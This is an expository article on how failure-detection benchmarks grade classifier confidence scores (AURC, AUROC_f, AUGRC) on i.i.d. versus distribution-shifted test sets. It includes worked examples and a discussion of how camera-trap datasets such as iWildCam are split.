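# Benchmarking failure detection under distribution shift: i.i.d. and shifted test sets in comparisons of confidence scores

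## What does a failure detection benchmark measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Ecologists use classifiers to sort wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras. Suppose a team trains one on pictures from a few dozen cameras, and it names the right animal in nine out of ten new pictures from those cameras. The team then puts up a camera in another valley, with different vegetation behind the animals and a different infrared flash. Accuracy will probably fall, but the output will look the same as before, with one species name per picture whether or not the name is correct.

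Failure detection is the attempt to catch a classifier's wrong predictions. The system computes a confidence score for each prediction, which should be high when the prediction is right and low when it is wrong, and people check the images with low scores. A failure detection benchmark compares ways of computing this score. Its makers run a classifier on test images whose true labels they know, mark every wrong prediction as a failure, and grade each confidence score by how well it separates the failures from the correct predictions. The grade depends a good deal on whether the test images come from the same cameras as the training images or from a new one.

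### The task

For an image $x$ and each class $c$, a classifier $m$ with learned parameters $w$ outputs a probability $P_m(y=c\mid x,w)$. Its prediction $\hat{y}$ is the class with the highest probability. The confidence score is a second function, $g$, which maps the image to a single number. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, write the combined system as

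$$(m,g)(x)=\begin{cases}P_m(y\mid x,w) & \text{if } g(x)\ge\tau\\ \text{filter} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest confidence at which the system accepts a prediction. If the confidence is lower, the system withholds its answer and a person or a slower model handles the input. The failure label is 1 if $\hat{y}$ differs from the true class and 0 otherwise. Only the benchmark's makers have this label at test time, so the system uses only $g$ to decide whether to accept a prediction.

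A classifier might label five photographs with confidences 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and get the third and fifth wrong. A threshold of 0.92 accepts two predictions, both correct. Lowering it to 0.60 adds the correct prediction at 0.70 but also the failure at 0.90. No threshold accepts all three correct predictions and rejects both failures, because one failure has a higher confidence than a correct prediction.

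Only the order of the scores matters here. If every score and the threshold are multiplied by ten, the system still accepts the same pictures. A confidence score therefore doesn't have to be a probability, and it doesn't have to be calibrated. When a score is calibrated, predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A score that gives 0.9 to every picture from a classifier with 90% accuracy is perfectly calibrated but useless for filtering. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a user who only wants a cut-off doesn't need calibration, because validation images are enough to find the threshold that filters, say, 20% of cases.

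### Where failures come from

An i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test set consists of held-out images from the same distribution as the training data, such as more pictures from the old cameras. Even on these images, the classifier will sometimes mistake a distant coyote for a fox, because the picture contains too little evidence or the model fits the data poorly.

Under covariate shift the images change but still belong to the training classes. It comes in several forms:

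- Corruption shift degrades the image itself, as when condensation on the lens blurs a deer. Benchmark makers usually produce it in software. A widely used collection, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies blur, noise and similar damage at five intensities.
- Domain shift comes from a new source of images: the camera in the next valley, or a scanner at another hospital.
- Unseen-subclass shift brings in a variety of a known class that was absent from training. If all the training bears were brown or black, a polar bear is such a case, and "bear" is still the right answer.

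New-class shift differs from other shifts because the correct answer is not one of the classes the classifier can predict. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary classifier that separates apes from bears. A photograph of a meerkat is a semantic new-class shift, because the animal is new but the context is similar. A photograph of a house number is a non-semantic one, because the context is different too. Researchers also call these "near" and "far" out-of-distribution images.

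A classifier can label a blurred deer or a polar bear correctly, but every image of a new class, such as the meerkat, is a failure by definition because none of the classifier's labels is correct. In the field, these kinds of shift overlap, since a new valley may well have a species that the old ones lacked.

Jaeger and colleagues use "sub-class shift" for both domain shift and unseen subclasses, so their "sub-class" results on wildlife camera images and on tissue slides from different hospitals concern domain shift as defined here. They took both image sets from WILDS, a collection of shifted datasets. They also warn that "subpopulation shift" means a change in the frequencies of categories in the WILDS terminology, whereas they use it for unseen varieties of a class.

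### The confidence scores that recur

A classifier's last layer produces one unbounded number per class, the logit $f_c(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(y=c\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, $g(x)=\max_c P(y=c\mid x)$, which requires no extra computation. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still call it the standard failure predictor. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, report that in earlier evaluations, elaborate alternatives rarely outperformed simple scores like this one.

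The maximum logit, $g(x)=\max_c f_c(x)$, is computed without softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so with two classes, logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and 1 (about 0.88 and 0.12). The maximum logit is 10 in the first case and 3 in the second. Its proponents think that the magnitude softmax discards helps to detect images from unfamiliar classes.

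Predictive entropy uses the whole probability vector: $H(x)=-\sum_c P(y=c\mid x)\ln P(y=c\mid x)$. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. High entropy means low confidence, so the confidence score is $-H(x)$.

Dropout switches off random units of a network, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on at test time, runs the network several times on the same image, and averages the resulting probability vectors. Jaeger and colleagues use 50 passes in their benchmark. The confidence score is the maximum or the negative entropy of the averaged vector. Other variants use the average entropy of the single passes, or subtract this average entropy from the entropy of the averaged vector to measure how much the passes disagree.

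ConfidNet is a small extra network that learns to estimate a classifier's confidence. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) propose it in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* because the maximum softmax probability is the largest class probability even when that class is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives fox 0.6, coyote 0.3 and dog 0.1, and the animal is a coyote. The maximum is 0.6, but the probability of the true class is only 0.3. With $K$ classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees a correct prediction, since no other class can exceed it. A value below $1/K$ guarantees a failure, since some other class must then lie above $1/K$. Between these bounds, the prediction may be right or wrong. The true class is unknown at test time, so ConfidNet learns to predict its probability from the classifier's internal features by minimising the squared error on training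 images. Training ConfidNet does not change the classifier's predictions.

Deep Gamblers builds the option of declining into training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, add an output $p_{K+1}$, the "reservation", to the $K$ class outputs, and train the network to maximise

$$\log\left(o\,p_y+p_{K+1}\right),$$

where $p_y$ is the output for the true class and $o$ is a payoff that the user sets. The network thus behaves like a bettor with a fixed stake. Everything on the right class earns $\log o$, everything in reserve earns $\log 1=0$, and everything on a wrong class is ruinous. The payoff has to lie between 1 and $K$: above $K$ the best strategy never reserves, and below 1 it never bets. A large reservation signals doubt, so the confidence score is $-p_{K+1}$.

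The Mahalanobis distance works from the features in a late layer of the network. With $h(x)$ for the feature vector, $\mu_c$ for the average feature vector of class $c$ in training and $\Sigma$ for the covariance that the classes share,

$$g(x)=-\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

An image far from every class average gets low confidence. Kalita and Singh point out that such scores are aimed more at unfamiliar inputs than at ordinary mistakes. For example, a fox that resembles a coyote may lie close to the coyote average and so get high confidence even if it is misclassified.

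Only some of these methods alter the classifier, and this difference matters for grading. Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, entropy and Mahalanobis distance can all be computed from one trained network. Averaging over dropout passes can change which class has the highest probability, and Deep Gamblers trains the network with a different objective.

### Four research traditions, four kinds of test

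Much of the modern work goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel posed two problems: predicting whether a classifier will err on a test image, and detecting whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data. They proposed the maximum softmax probability as a score for both problems, but tested it on different images for each.

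Hendrycks and Gimpel tested error detection on the ordinary test sets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). With the wide residual network they trained in 2016, a random correct prediction had higher confidence than a random incorrect one 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87% of the time on CIFAR-100. For the second problem, detecting images from a different distribution, they compared the CIFAR-10 test images with photographs of scenes from another dataset. A random CIFAR-10 image had higher confidence than a random scene 95% of the time. They open the paper by warning that classifiers tend to fail when training and test distributions differ, but in their image experiments they tested error detection only where the distributions match.

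They also left it unclear which test images belong to the "in-distribution" group, and later work has the same ambiguity. One passage includes only correctly classified test images, while another includes all test images. A misclassified CIFAR-10 image is therefore either excluded from the comparison or counted as an image that a good score should accept.

The two problems grew into separate fields, and the field that studies the first is called misclassification detection. In that field, Corbière and colleagues tested ConfidNet on the standard test sets of MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all i.i.d. with the classifiers' training data.

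Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection took up the second. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the name and with the practice of using existing datasets as the OOD images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN method, shows how the field measures performance. At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, ODIN cut the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. That figure does not measure whether the classifier was right about the in-distribution images it accepted.

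Selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, is older than both and dates back to work on character recognition in the 1950s. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks with a procedure that picks a threshold to meet a target error rate. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the procedure guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the network's top five guesses would miss the true class in at most 2% of accepted cases, while the network still answered on almost 60% of test images. The proof assumes that later images come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, and this was also the case in the experiments.

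Researchers who study predictive uncertainty test more broadly whether a model's probabilities are meaningful. Among them, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested shifted data most extensively, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They applied 80 distortions (16 types at five strengths) to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and also tested the CIFAR-10 models on house numbers from SVHN, which belong to none of the classes those models had learned. Their main measures were likelihood, calibration error and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer. They left out methods from OOD detection and selective classification because, they said, differing assumptions made a fair comparison "challenging".

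These fields often described the same task. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), the journal sequel to the ConfidNet paper, states that failure prediction amounts to thresholding a confidence function, as does classification with a reject option. Even so, nobody could compare the published results. Likelihood and Brier score need a full probability vector, so they cannot evaluate a Mahalanobis distance. A score's success rate at detecting house numbers among CIFAR images doesn't show how many of a classifier's errors on CIFAR images it would catch. According to Jaeger and colleagues, nobody before them had compared ConfidNet with Deep Gamblers, though both appeared in 2019 and both train a network to output its own confidence.

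### Three requirements for a common test

Jaeger and colleagues therefore set three requirements. The first is a single metric that applies to any confidence score and accounts for that score's effect on the classifier. Misclassification detection usually reports AUROC_f, the chance that a random correct prediction gets higher confidence than a random failure, which can miss this effect. For example, a classifier might have 10 failures in 100 images, each ranked below 80% of the correct predictions, for an AUROC_f of 0.80. A new training method then causes 10 more failures, all ranked below every correct prediction. If the original failures still rank below 80% of the correct predictions, AUROC_f rises to 0.90 even though the classifier makes twice as many mistakes.

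Corbière and colleagues reported that ConfidNet beat Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this in 2022 using AUROC_f and a VGG-13 network. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate. It had a better AURC, which averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all thresholds, on CIFAR-100 (6.7% against 7.3%). On CIFAR-10 the gap was about 0.01 percentage points, too small to support a conclusion.

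The requirement matters only when a confidence score changes the classifier. When all the scores are computed from the same trained network, they are evaluated on the same failures, so the classifier's accuracy does not affect the comparison. Shin and Kim use e-AURC, which subtracts a term for the classifier's accuracy from AURC. Jaeger and colleagues object to that subtraction in general, but it cannot change the ranking of scores that share a classifier and test set.

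The second requirement is a varied set of failure sources. Robustness researchers had already built many datasets with realistic shifts, but hardly anyone had used them to test confidence scores. Apart from a few studies, such as that of Ovadia and colleagues, tests used either i.i.d. images or entirely new classes. Jaeger and colleagues find the phrase "near out-of-distribution" misleading for new classes, since a familiar animal photographed by an unfamiliar camera is nearer to the training data. Practice in 2026 is mixed. Shin and Kim evaluate on several hundred combinations of shift and network, including photographs of household objects in unusual positions. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of selective classification named for guarding against distribution shift, uses only clean in-distribution data, as the paper states.

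The third requirement is that the classifier's own failures serve as the labels. OOD detection labels each image as inlier or outlier regardless of whether the classifier gets it right. In the example of apes and bears, a photograph of an unfamiliar breed of ape may count as an outlier even if it is correctly classified as an ape, and how unfamiliar the breed must be is subjective. An ordinary bear misclassified as an ape counts as an inlier, so the benchmark rewards a score for assigning high confidence to that mistake. Jaeger and colleagues accept outlier labels in anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier with errors to count, but they object to papers that claim to detect a classifier's mistakes and then test for something else.

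## How is a confidence score graded?

To grade a confidence score, a benchmark can sort all test predictions from most to least confident and mark each one correct or wrong. A good score puts the failures at the end of this list. No practical score does this perfectly, and metrics differ in how heavily they penalize a misplaced failure and in whether a classifier with more failures gets a worse grade.

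### Coverage, selective risk and AUROC_f

Coverage is the share of the $N$ test images whose predictions the system accepts at a threshold $\tau$. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions. If $y_{f,i}$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct prediction, and a square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}[g(x_i)\ge\tau],\qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i y_{f,i}\,[g(x_i)\ge\tau]}{\sum_i [g(x_i)\ge\tau]}.$$

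In the earlier example of five photographs, a threshold of 0.92 gives a coverage of 40% and a selective risk of zero. At 0.60, the coverage is 80% and the selective risk is one in four. A team that has chosen a threshold needs only its coverage and selective risk. A benchmark's makers rarely know which threshold users will choose, so they want a metric that takes all thresholds into account.

AUROC_f does this by comparing every correct prediction with every failure. If $C$ is the set of correct predictions and $F$ the set of failures,

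$$\text{AUROC}_f=\frac{1}{|C|\,|F|}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j\in F}[g(x_i)>g(x_j)],$$

with half a point for each tie. In the five photographs, the correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs (the exception is the failure at 0.90, which ranks above the correct prediction at 0.70), so AUROC_f is 0.83. A perfect score reaches 1, and random numbers give about 0.5 whatever the classifier's accuracy.

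### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, found no agreed way to measure how well a score ranks predictions, and proposed one based on selective risk. Accept the most confident prediction, then the two most confident, and so on down to the last, and note the selective risk each time. AURC is the mean of these $N$ values:

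$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{failures among the } k \text{ most confident predictions}}{k}.$$

The risk-coverage curve plots the same values against coverage. One network misclassified about 29% of all CIFAR-100 test images but only about 6% of the half with the highest confidence.

Even a perfect confidence score has an AURC above zero, because at full coverage the system accepts every failure. If the classifier's error rate is $e$, a perfect score keeps the selective risk at zero up to a coverage of $1-e$. From there on, every additional prediction is a failure, so the selective risk at coverage $c$ is $(c-(1-e))/c$. The best reachable AURC is therefore

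$$\text{AURC}^*=\int_{1-e}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-e}{c}\right)dc=e+(1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

Excess AURC is $\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*$, which is zero for a perfect confidence score. The formula in the paper by Jaeger and colleagues has conflicting signs on its two sides, so the original definition is safer. On small test sets the integral only approximates $\text{AURC}^*$, so it is better to compute the AURC of the perfect ranking directly.

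### A ten-image example

Suppose a classifier gets two of ten images wrong, and two confidence scores rank its predictions. Score A gives one failure the highest confidence and the other the lowest. Score B ranks the failures fifth and sixth.

Scores A and B both have an AUROC_f of 0.5. Under score A, one failure ranks above all eight correct predictions and the other ranks below all eight. Under score B, each failure ranks above four correct predictions and below the other four.

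The AURC of score A is about twice that of score B. Under score A, the first and last accepted predictions are wrong, so the ten selective risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/9, and finally 2/10, with a mean of 0.303. Under score B, the first four selective risks are zero, followed by 1/5, 2/6, 2/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 2/10, with a mean of 0.149.

The gap comes almost entirely from the failure at the top. A failure at rank $t$ adds $1/k$ to the selective risk at every step $k$ from $t$ onwards, so it contributes

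$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

to AURC. With ten images this comes to 0.293 at rank 1, 0.085 at rank 5 and 0.010 at rank 10. Moving a failure from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.1, but moving it from ninth to tenth lowers AURC by only 0.011.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives a compact form of this weighting for large test sets. A failure has weight $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of images with confidence no higher than its own. The weights average 1 over all images, so AURC is an error rate that gives more weight to confident failures. A failure at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the boundary of the most confident 1% has a weight of 4.6. The weight grows without limit as $G$ approaches 1.

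### The case against AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that this emphasis is a mistake. Several of them had worked with Jaeger on the 2022 benchmark and recommended AURC there as the main metric for failure detection.

Their argument starts from what selective risk means. It is the chance that a prediction is wrong given that the system has accepted it, which is what a patient with an accepted diagnosis would want to know. Someone comparing systems before any patient has arrived needs a different quantity, they argue: the chance that a prediction will be wrong and also get through. They call this the generalized risk:

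$$\text{generalized risk}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_{f,i}\,[g(x_i)\ge\tau].$$

The generalized risk is the number of wrong accepted predictions divided by the number of all images, rather than only the accepted ones. If a system accepts 10 of 100 predictions and one is wrong, the selective risk is 10% and the generalized risk is 1%. If it accepts 50 and five are wrong, the selective risk is still 10%, but the generalized risk is 5%. The generalized risk means little without the coverage, since a system that rejects everything has a generalized risk of zero.

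AUGRC averages the generalized risk over all coverages, as AURC does with selective risk. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn image is a failure and has higher confidence than a second randomly drawn image. For large test sets, with accuracy $a=1-e$,

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a\,e+\tfrac{1}{2}e^2.$$

The first term measures how bad the ranking is. The second remains even when the ranking is perfect, and it depends only on the error rate. AUGRC lies between 0 and 0.5, and lower is better.

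In the ten-image example, the average over the ten thresholds is 0.11 for both scores. The large-sample formula gives 0.10, and on a set of $N$ images it differs from the average by $e/2N$. Moving a failure down one place lowers AUGRC by 0.01, wherever the failure starts. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, a failure's weight in AUGRC is $G$.

Traub and colleagues also object that AURC can improve when everything else gets worse. They show this with twenty constructed predictions, but ten are enough. Suppose score C comes from a worse classifier with three failures, at ranks 4, 5 and 6.

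| Ranking | Failures at ranks | Accuracy | AUROC_f | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9, 10 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Score A | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.11 |
| Score B | 5, 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.11 |
| Score C | 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0.18 |

Score C comes with lower accuracy and a lower AUROC_f than score A, but a better AURC. AUGRC can't produce this reversal because it always falls when accuracy or AUROC_f rises and the other stays fixed.

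Whether the reversal is an error depends on how the system is used. Someone who accepts only the three most confident predictions is much better off with score C, which has no failures there. At four accepted predictions the two scores are equal, and from five upwards score A has the lower selective risk. AURC gives every coverage the same weight, including very low ones, where a single failure sharply raises the selective risk. That may suit an application that uses only near-certain predictions, but it suits a wildlife survey less well if the classifier is meant to process most of the pictures. When some coverages are irrelevant to an application, Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over the relevant range only.

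Wrong labels are a more practical problem for AURC. On the CIFAR-10 test set, Traub and colleagues compare the Deep Gamblers reservation with the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout. The Deep Gamblers network is more accurate and its score has the higher AUROC_f, but dropout has the better AURC. A handful of very confident errors, out of the 446 the Deep Gamblers network makes, account for much of its disadvantage. When the researchers inspected both methods' most confident failures, they found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels. In a test set of 9,000 images, the size used here, the top-ranked failure counts about 14 times as much as a failure at the median in AURC, and about twice as much in AUGRC. If the top failures are often labelling mistakes, AURC puts the most weight on the least reliable labels. This is a better reason to distrust AURC than the constructed examples, though it rests on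 a close look at one dataset.

### How often the choice of metric matters

Traub and colleagues regraded 13 confidence scores on the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six i.i.d. test sets. They averaged the ranks over 500 bootstrap samples of each test set, and significance tests suggested that both rankings were stable.

The grading formula alone probably accounts for less than that count suggests. The main comparison also used each metric to choose training settings on validation images, namely the Deep Gamblers payoff and whether to train with dropout, so the two rankings could involve different networks. On wildlife camera images from new locations, the entropy of a Deep Gamblers network came fourth by AURC and tenth by AUGRC. When AUGRC was used to choose the settings for both rankings, the same score came tenth in both.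 With those settings, switching from AURC to AUGRC brings a new score into the top three on only two of the original test sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers).

Some of the larger jumps in rank also involve tiny differences. On the i.i.d. images of BREEDS, a benchmark built from ImageNet photographs, dropout entropy falls from fifth place to ninth even with the settings fixed. But its AUGRC is 0.00698, compared with 0.00686 for the maximum softmax probability in fourth place. Jaeger and colleagues had already warned that a table of ranks doesn't show how large each lead is. On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers reservation climbs from eighth to third without any change in the settings, and this change is easier to take seriously.

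Later researchers still use AURC. Zhou and colleagues summarise the objection without disputing it, then treat AURC as a loss that a network can minimise in training. They also studied how well a finite test set estimates the population AURC. The usual estimate is generally biased but converges on the true value as the test set grows, so the bias matters mainly for small sets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compute both AURC and AUGRC and include the ranks under each in their statistical tests. Reporting both seems sensible for now, since a ranking that holds under both metrics doesn't depend on which one is preferred.

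AUGRC is also useful when accuracy is a poor measure. In a camera survey, most of the pictures may show a few common species, so a classifier can have high accuracy while failing on every rare species. The generalized risk can use a graded error instead of a yes-or-no failure label, so a mistake on a rare species can count for more. AUROC_f cannot use graded errors because it compares correct predictions with failures. AURC can, but Traub and colleagues suspect, without having tested it, that this would make AURC even more sensitive to confident failures.

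### Why i.i.d. and shifted results are on different scales

Shift usually raises the error rate, which by itself changes most of these metrics. For example, Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark includes Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. A convolutional network classified 94.0% of the i.i.d. test images correctly, but only 73.9% of the images from another hospital.

The table compares the grades that Jaeger and colleagues and Traub and colleagues measured for the classifier's maximum softmax probability with the grades that a perfect ranking and a random ranking would get at the same accuracy. The perfect and random values follow from the formulas above. A random ranking has the same expected error rate at every coverage, so its AURC is $e$ and its AUGRC is $e/2$.

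| | I.i.d. images | Images from another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 73.9% |
| AURC, perfect ranking | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| AURC, maximum softmax probability | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| AURC, random ranking | 0.060 | 0.261 |
| AUGRC, perfect ranking | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| AUGRC, maximum softmax probability | 0.008 | 0.091 |
| AUGRC, random ranking | 0.030 | 0.131 |

A lower AURC is better, but even a flawless confidence score would have an AURC of 0.037 on the new hospital's images, more than three times the 0.010 that the ordinary softmax score reaches on the i.i.d. images. So an AURC of 0.010 on one test set and 0.143 on another doesn't show by itself that the confidence score has deteriorated. AURC comparisons are safe only between confidence scores on the same test set.

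In this case the ranking did get worse. AUROC_f, which doesn't depend on the number of failures in this way, fell from 0.892 to 0.712. According to the AUGRC formula, if accuracy had dropped to 73.9% but AUROC_f had stayed at 0.892, AUGRC would have risen from 0.008 to about 0.055. As a rough split, more than half of the increase to 0.091 comes from the additional mistakes and the rest from worse ranking.

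Geifman and colleagues introduced excess AURC, which subtracts the best reachable AURC, partly to make results comparable across problems. But the excess still depends on accuracy. A random ranking has an excess AURC of $-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$, which is 0.058 and 0.224 at the two accuracies in the table, although random scores are equally useless on both sets. Cattelan and Silva later rescaled the excess to a fixed range. Traub and colleagues object that the rescaled value is still a linear function of AURC, so it keeps the heavy weight on confident failures.

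Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier replace raw values with ranks within each test set, so differences in scale between sets do not affect the comparison. A confidence score that comes second on a test set is ranked second whether the AURC values there lie near 0.01 or near 0.2. However, the ranks do not show how far apart the scores' raw values are. Pooling i.i.d. and shifted images into one test set also produces a single number, but a confidence score can then get a better result simply by separating the two groups.

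### When a method changes the classifier

A method that alters the classifier also changes which predictions are wrong, so AUROC_f can rise even when the classifier makes more mistakes. A comparison can be unfair even when the classifiers are equally accurate.

Jaeger and colleagues give an example in which several methods assign the same confidences to the same pictures of apes and bears. One method changes which pictures the classifier gets wrong, but not how many, and another leaves the predictions unchanged. Their AUROC_f values differ even though their confidences and accuracy are identical.

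On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC_f than Monte Carlo dropout (0.889 vs. 0.875) but a lower accuracy (73.3% vs. 75.5%). ConfidNet ranked first of 12 scores by AUROC_f but sixth by AURC.

Reporting accuracy beside AUROC_f reveals the conflict but doesn't show how to weigh ConfidNet's 1.4-point lead in AUROC_f against its 2.2-point deficit in accuracy. The AUGRC formula weighs them by adding two terms. The first is 0.022 for ConfidNet and 0.023 for dropout, so ConfidNet's better ranking lowers its AUGRC by about 0.001. The second is 0.036 for ConfidNet and 0.030 for dropout, so ConfidNet's additional errors raise its AUGRC by about 0.006. The totals are close to the values that Traub and colleagues measured, 0.0575 for ConfidNet and 0.0531 for dropout. In this comparison, dropout lets fewer failures through according to both AURC and AUGRC.

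Excess AURC reverses the ranking here. Subtracting the best AURC reachable at each network's accuracy leaves about 0.033 for ConfidNet and 0.034 for dropout, so ConfidNet is slightly better. The subtraction removes much of dropout's credit for preventing mistakes.

### Ties and rounding

The formulas above assume that no two predictions have the same confidence. Real scores often tie, especially at 0 and 1, and software has handled ties differently. Jaeger and colleagues found that the original AURC code put tied predictions in an arbitrary order, so the result depended partly on chance. The code released with ConfidNet let the selective risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that the score could reach. This favors a score that gives thousands of images the same top confidence, because its curve stops at a high coverage and the range below that counts as free of risk. The code by Jaeger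 and colleagues treats each group of ties as one step and carries the last measured risk down to zero coverage.

Rounding can also cause ties. When one logit is far above the others, the softmax probability is so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues measured this effect on a vision transformer, which was more confident than their convolutional network. With standard 32-bit numbers, rounding affected 82% of its CIFAR-10 predictions, and the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC_f of 0.859 and an AURC of 0.0035. With 64-bit numbers, the AUROC_f rose to 0.949 and the AURC fell to 0.00095, while the network's accuracy stayed at 98.8%. A new method can therefore seem to beat the softmax baseline only because the baseline's scores were rounded. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit precision, or first dividing the logits by a constant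 so that fewer probabilities round to 1.

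## How are camera-trap and other photo datasets split?

A camera trap is a camera that ecologists leave in one place for weeks. A sensor triggers it when something warm or moving passes. It usually takes a short burst at about one frame per second, so one visit from a deer can produce several nearly identical pictures. Many frames show only the background, because wind and rising heat also trigger the sensor and animals walk out of view mid-burst.

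A camera trap doesn't move, so its pictures have the same trees, angle and kind of flash, and the same animals tend to appear in them. One camera may stand on a coyote trail and another beside a pond full of birds. A network trained on these pictures can learn to associate a particular rock with coyotes, which works until it is given pictures from somewhere else. A new camera changes the background, the lighting and the species mix at once, and benchmark makers have controlled these changes to very different degrees.

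### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, found that earlier studies of camera-trap classifiers had not reported results at unseen locations. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 animal classes and a label for empty frames. Staying within one region kept the plants and animals fairly constant, so mainly the view changed from camera to camera.

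Nine randomly chosen cameras supplied the shifted test set (23,275 images), and a tenth supplied shifted validation images. The other ten cameras supplied the i.i.d. test set (15,827 images), taken on odd days, and the training and validation images, taken on even days. Beery and colleagues alternated the days because vegetation and animal populations change with the seasons, so splitting at a single date would have added another shift.

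Their convolutional network misclassified 19.1% of the animal pictures from familiar cameras and 41.0% of those from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.1% and 19.6%, but the rate for new cameras was still more than double the rate for familiar ones. The species mix was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't account for the gap. The network made some mistakes with high confidence. In one burst from a new camera, it classified a bobcat as a cat in all three frames, with an average confidence of 0.82.

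Training on more pictures from the same ten cameras improved accuracy on new cameras only slightly, from 80.6% of crops classified correctly with a quarter of the training images to 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues expected the gap in accuracy between familiar and new cameras to narrow with many more training cameras.

### The iWildCam split

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) adapts a much larger collection, iWildCam 2020. Its version has 182 classes, including "empty", and 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries.

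| Set | Cameras | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| I.i.d. validation | training cameras, other days | 7,314 |
| I.i.d. test | training cameras, other days | 8,154 |
| Shifted validation | 32 new cameras | 14,961 |
| Shifted test | 48 new cameras | 42,791 |

Koh and colleagues first divided the cameras at random into three groups. Within the largest group, they randomly assigned dates to training, i.i.d. validation or i.i.d. testing. If a camera had too few dates to appear in all three sets, they put all its pictures into training. They also removed test images whose class doesn't occur in the training set, so the shifted test set contains no new species, unlike many real deployments.

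Jaeger and colleagues kept the training set (129,809 images) and the shifted test set (42,791 images) unchanged. They took 1,000 images out of the i.i.d. test set for validation, which left 7,154 i.i.d. test images.

Papers that use iWildCam report different split sizes, so the dataset's name alone doesn't identify the split. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) refers to the official WILDS splits but lists 204,888 training and 95,945 test images. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) gives about 201,399 training images from 323 locations and 60,029 test images from 91 others. Neither pair of image counts matches the one that Koh and colleagues published, so accuracies in different papers may have been measured on different images.

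Some ecologists give every frame of a burst the same species label, even frames taken after the animal has left. A classifier that confidently answers "empty" for such a frame is right, but the benchmark counts a failure. Koh and colleagues consider this label noise equally common at old and new cameras. It could still distort a comparison of confidence scores, because AURC puts so much weight on confident failures.

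### What leaks between frames

Splitting a camera-trap dataset at random, image by image, would put frames from the same burst in both the training and test sets. In iWildCam, about 89% of the pictures from the 243 training cameras are training images. With that share and bursts of three frames, the chance that a test frame has at least one other frame from its burst in the training set would be $1-0.11^2$, or about 99%.

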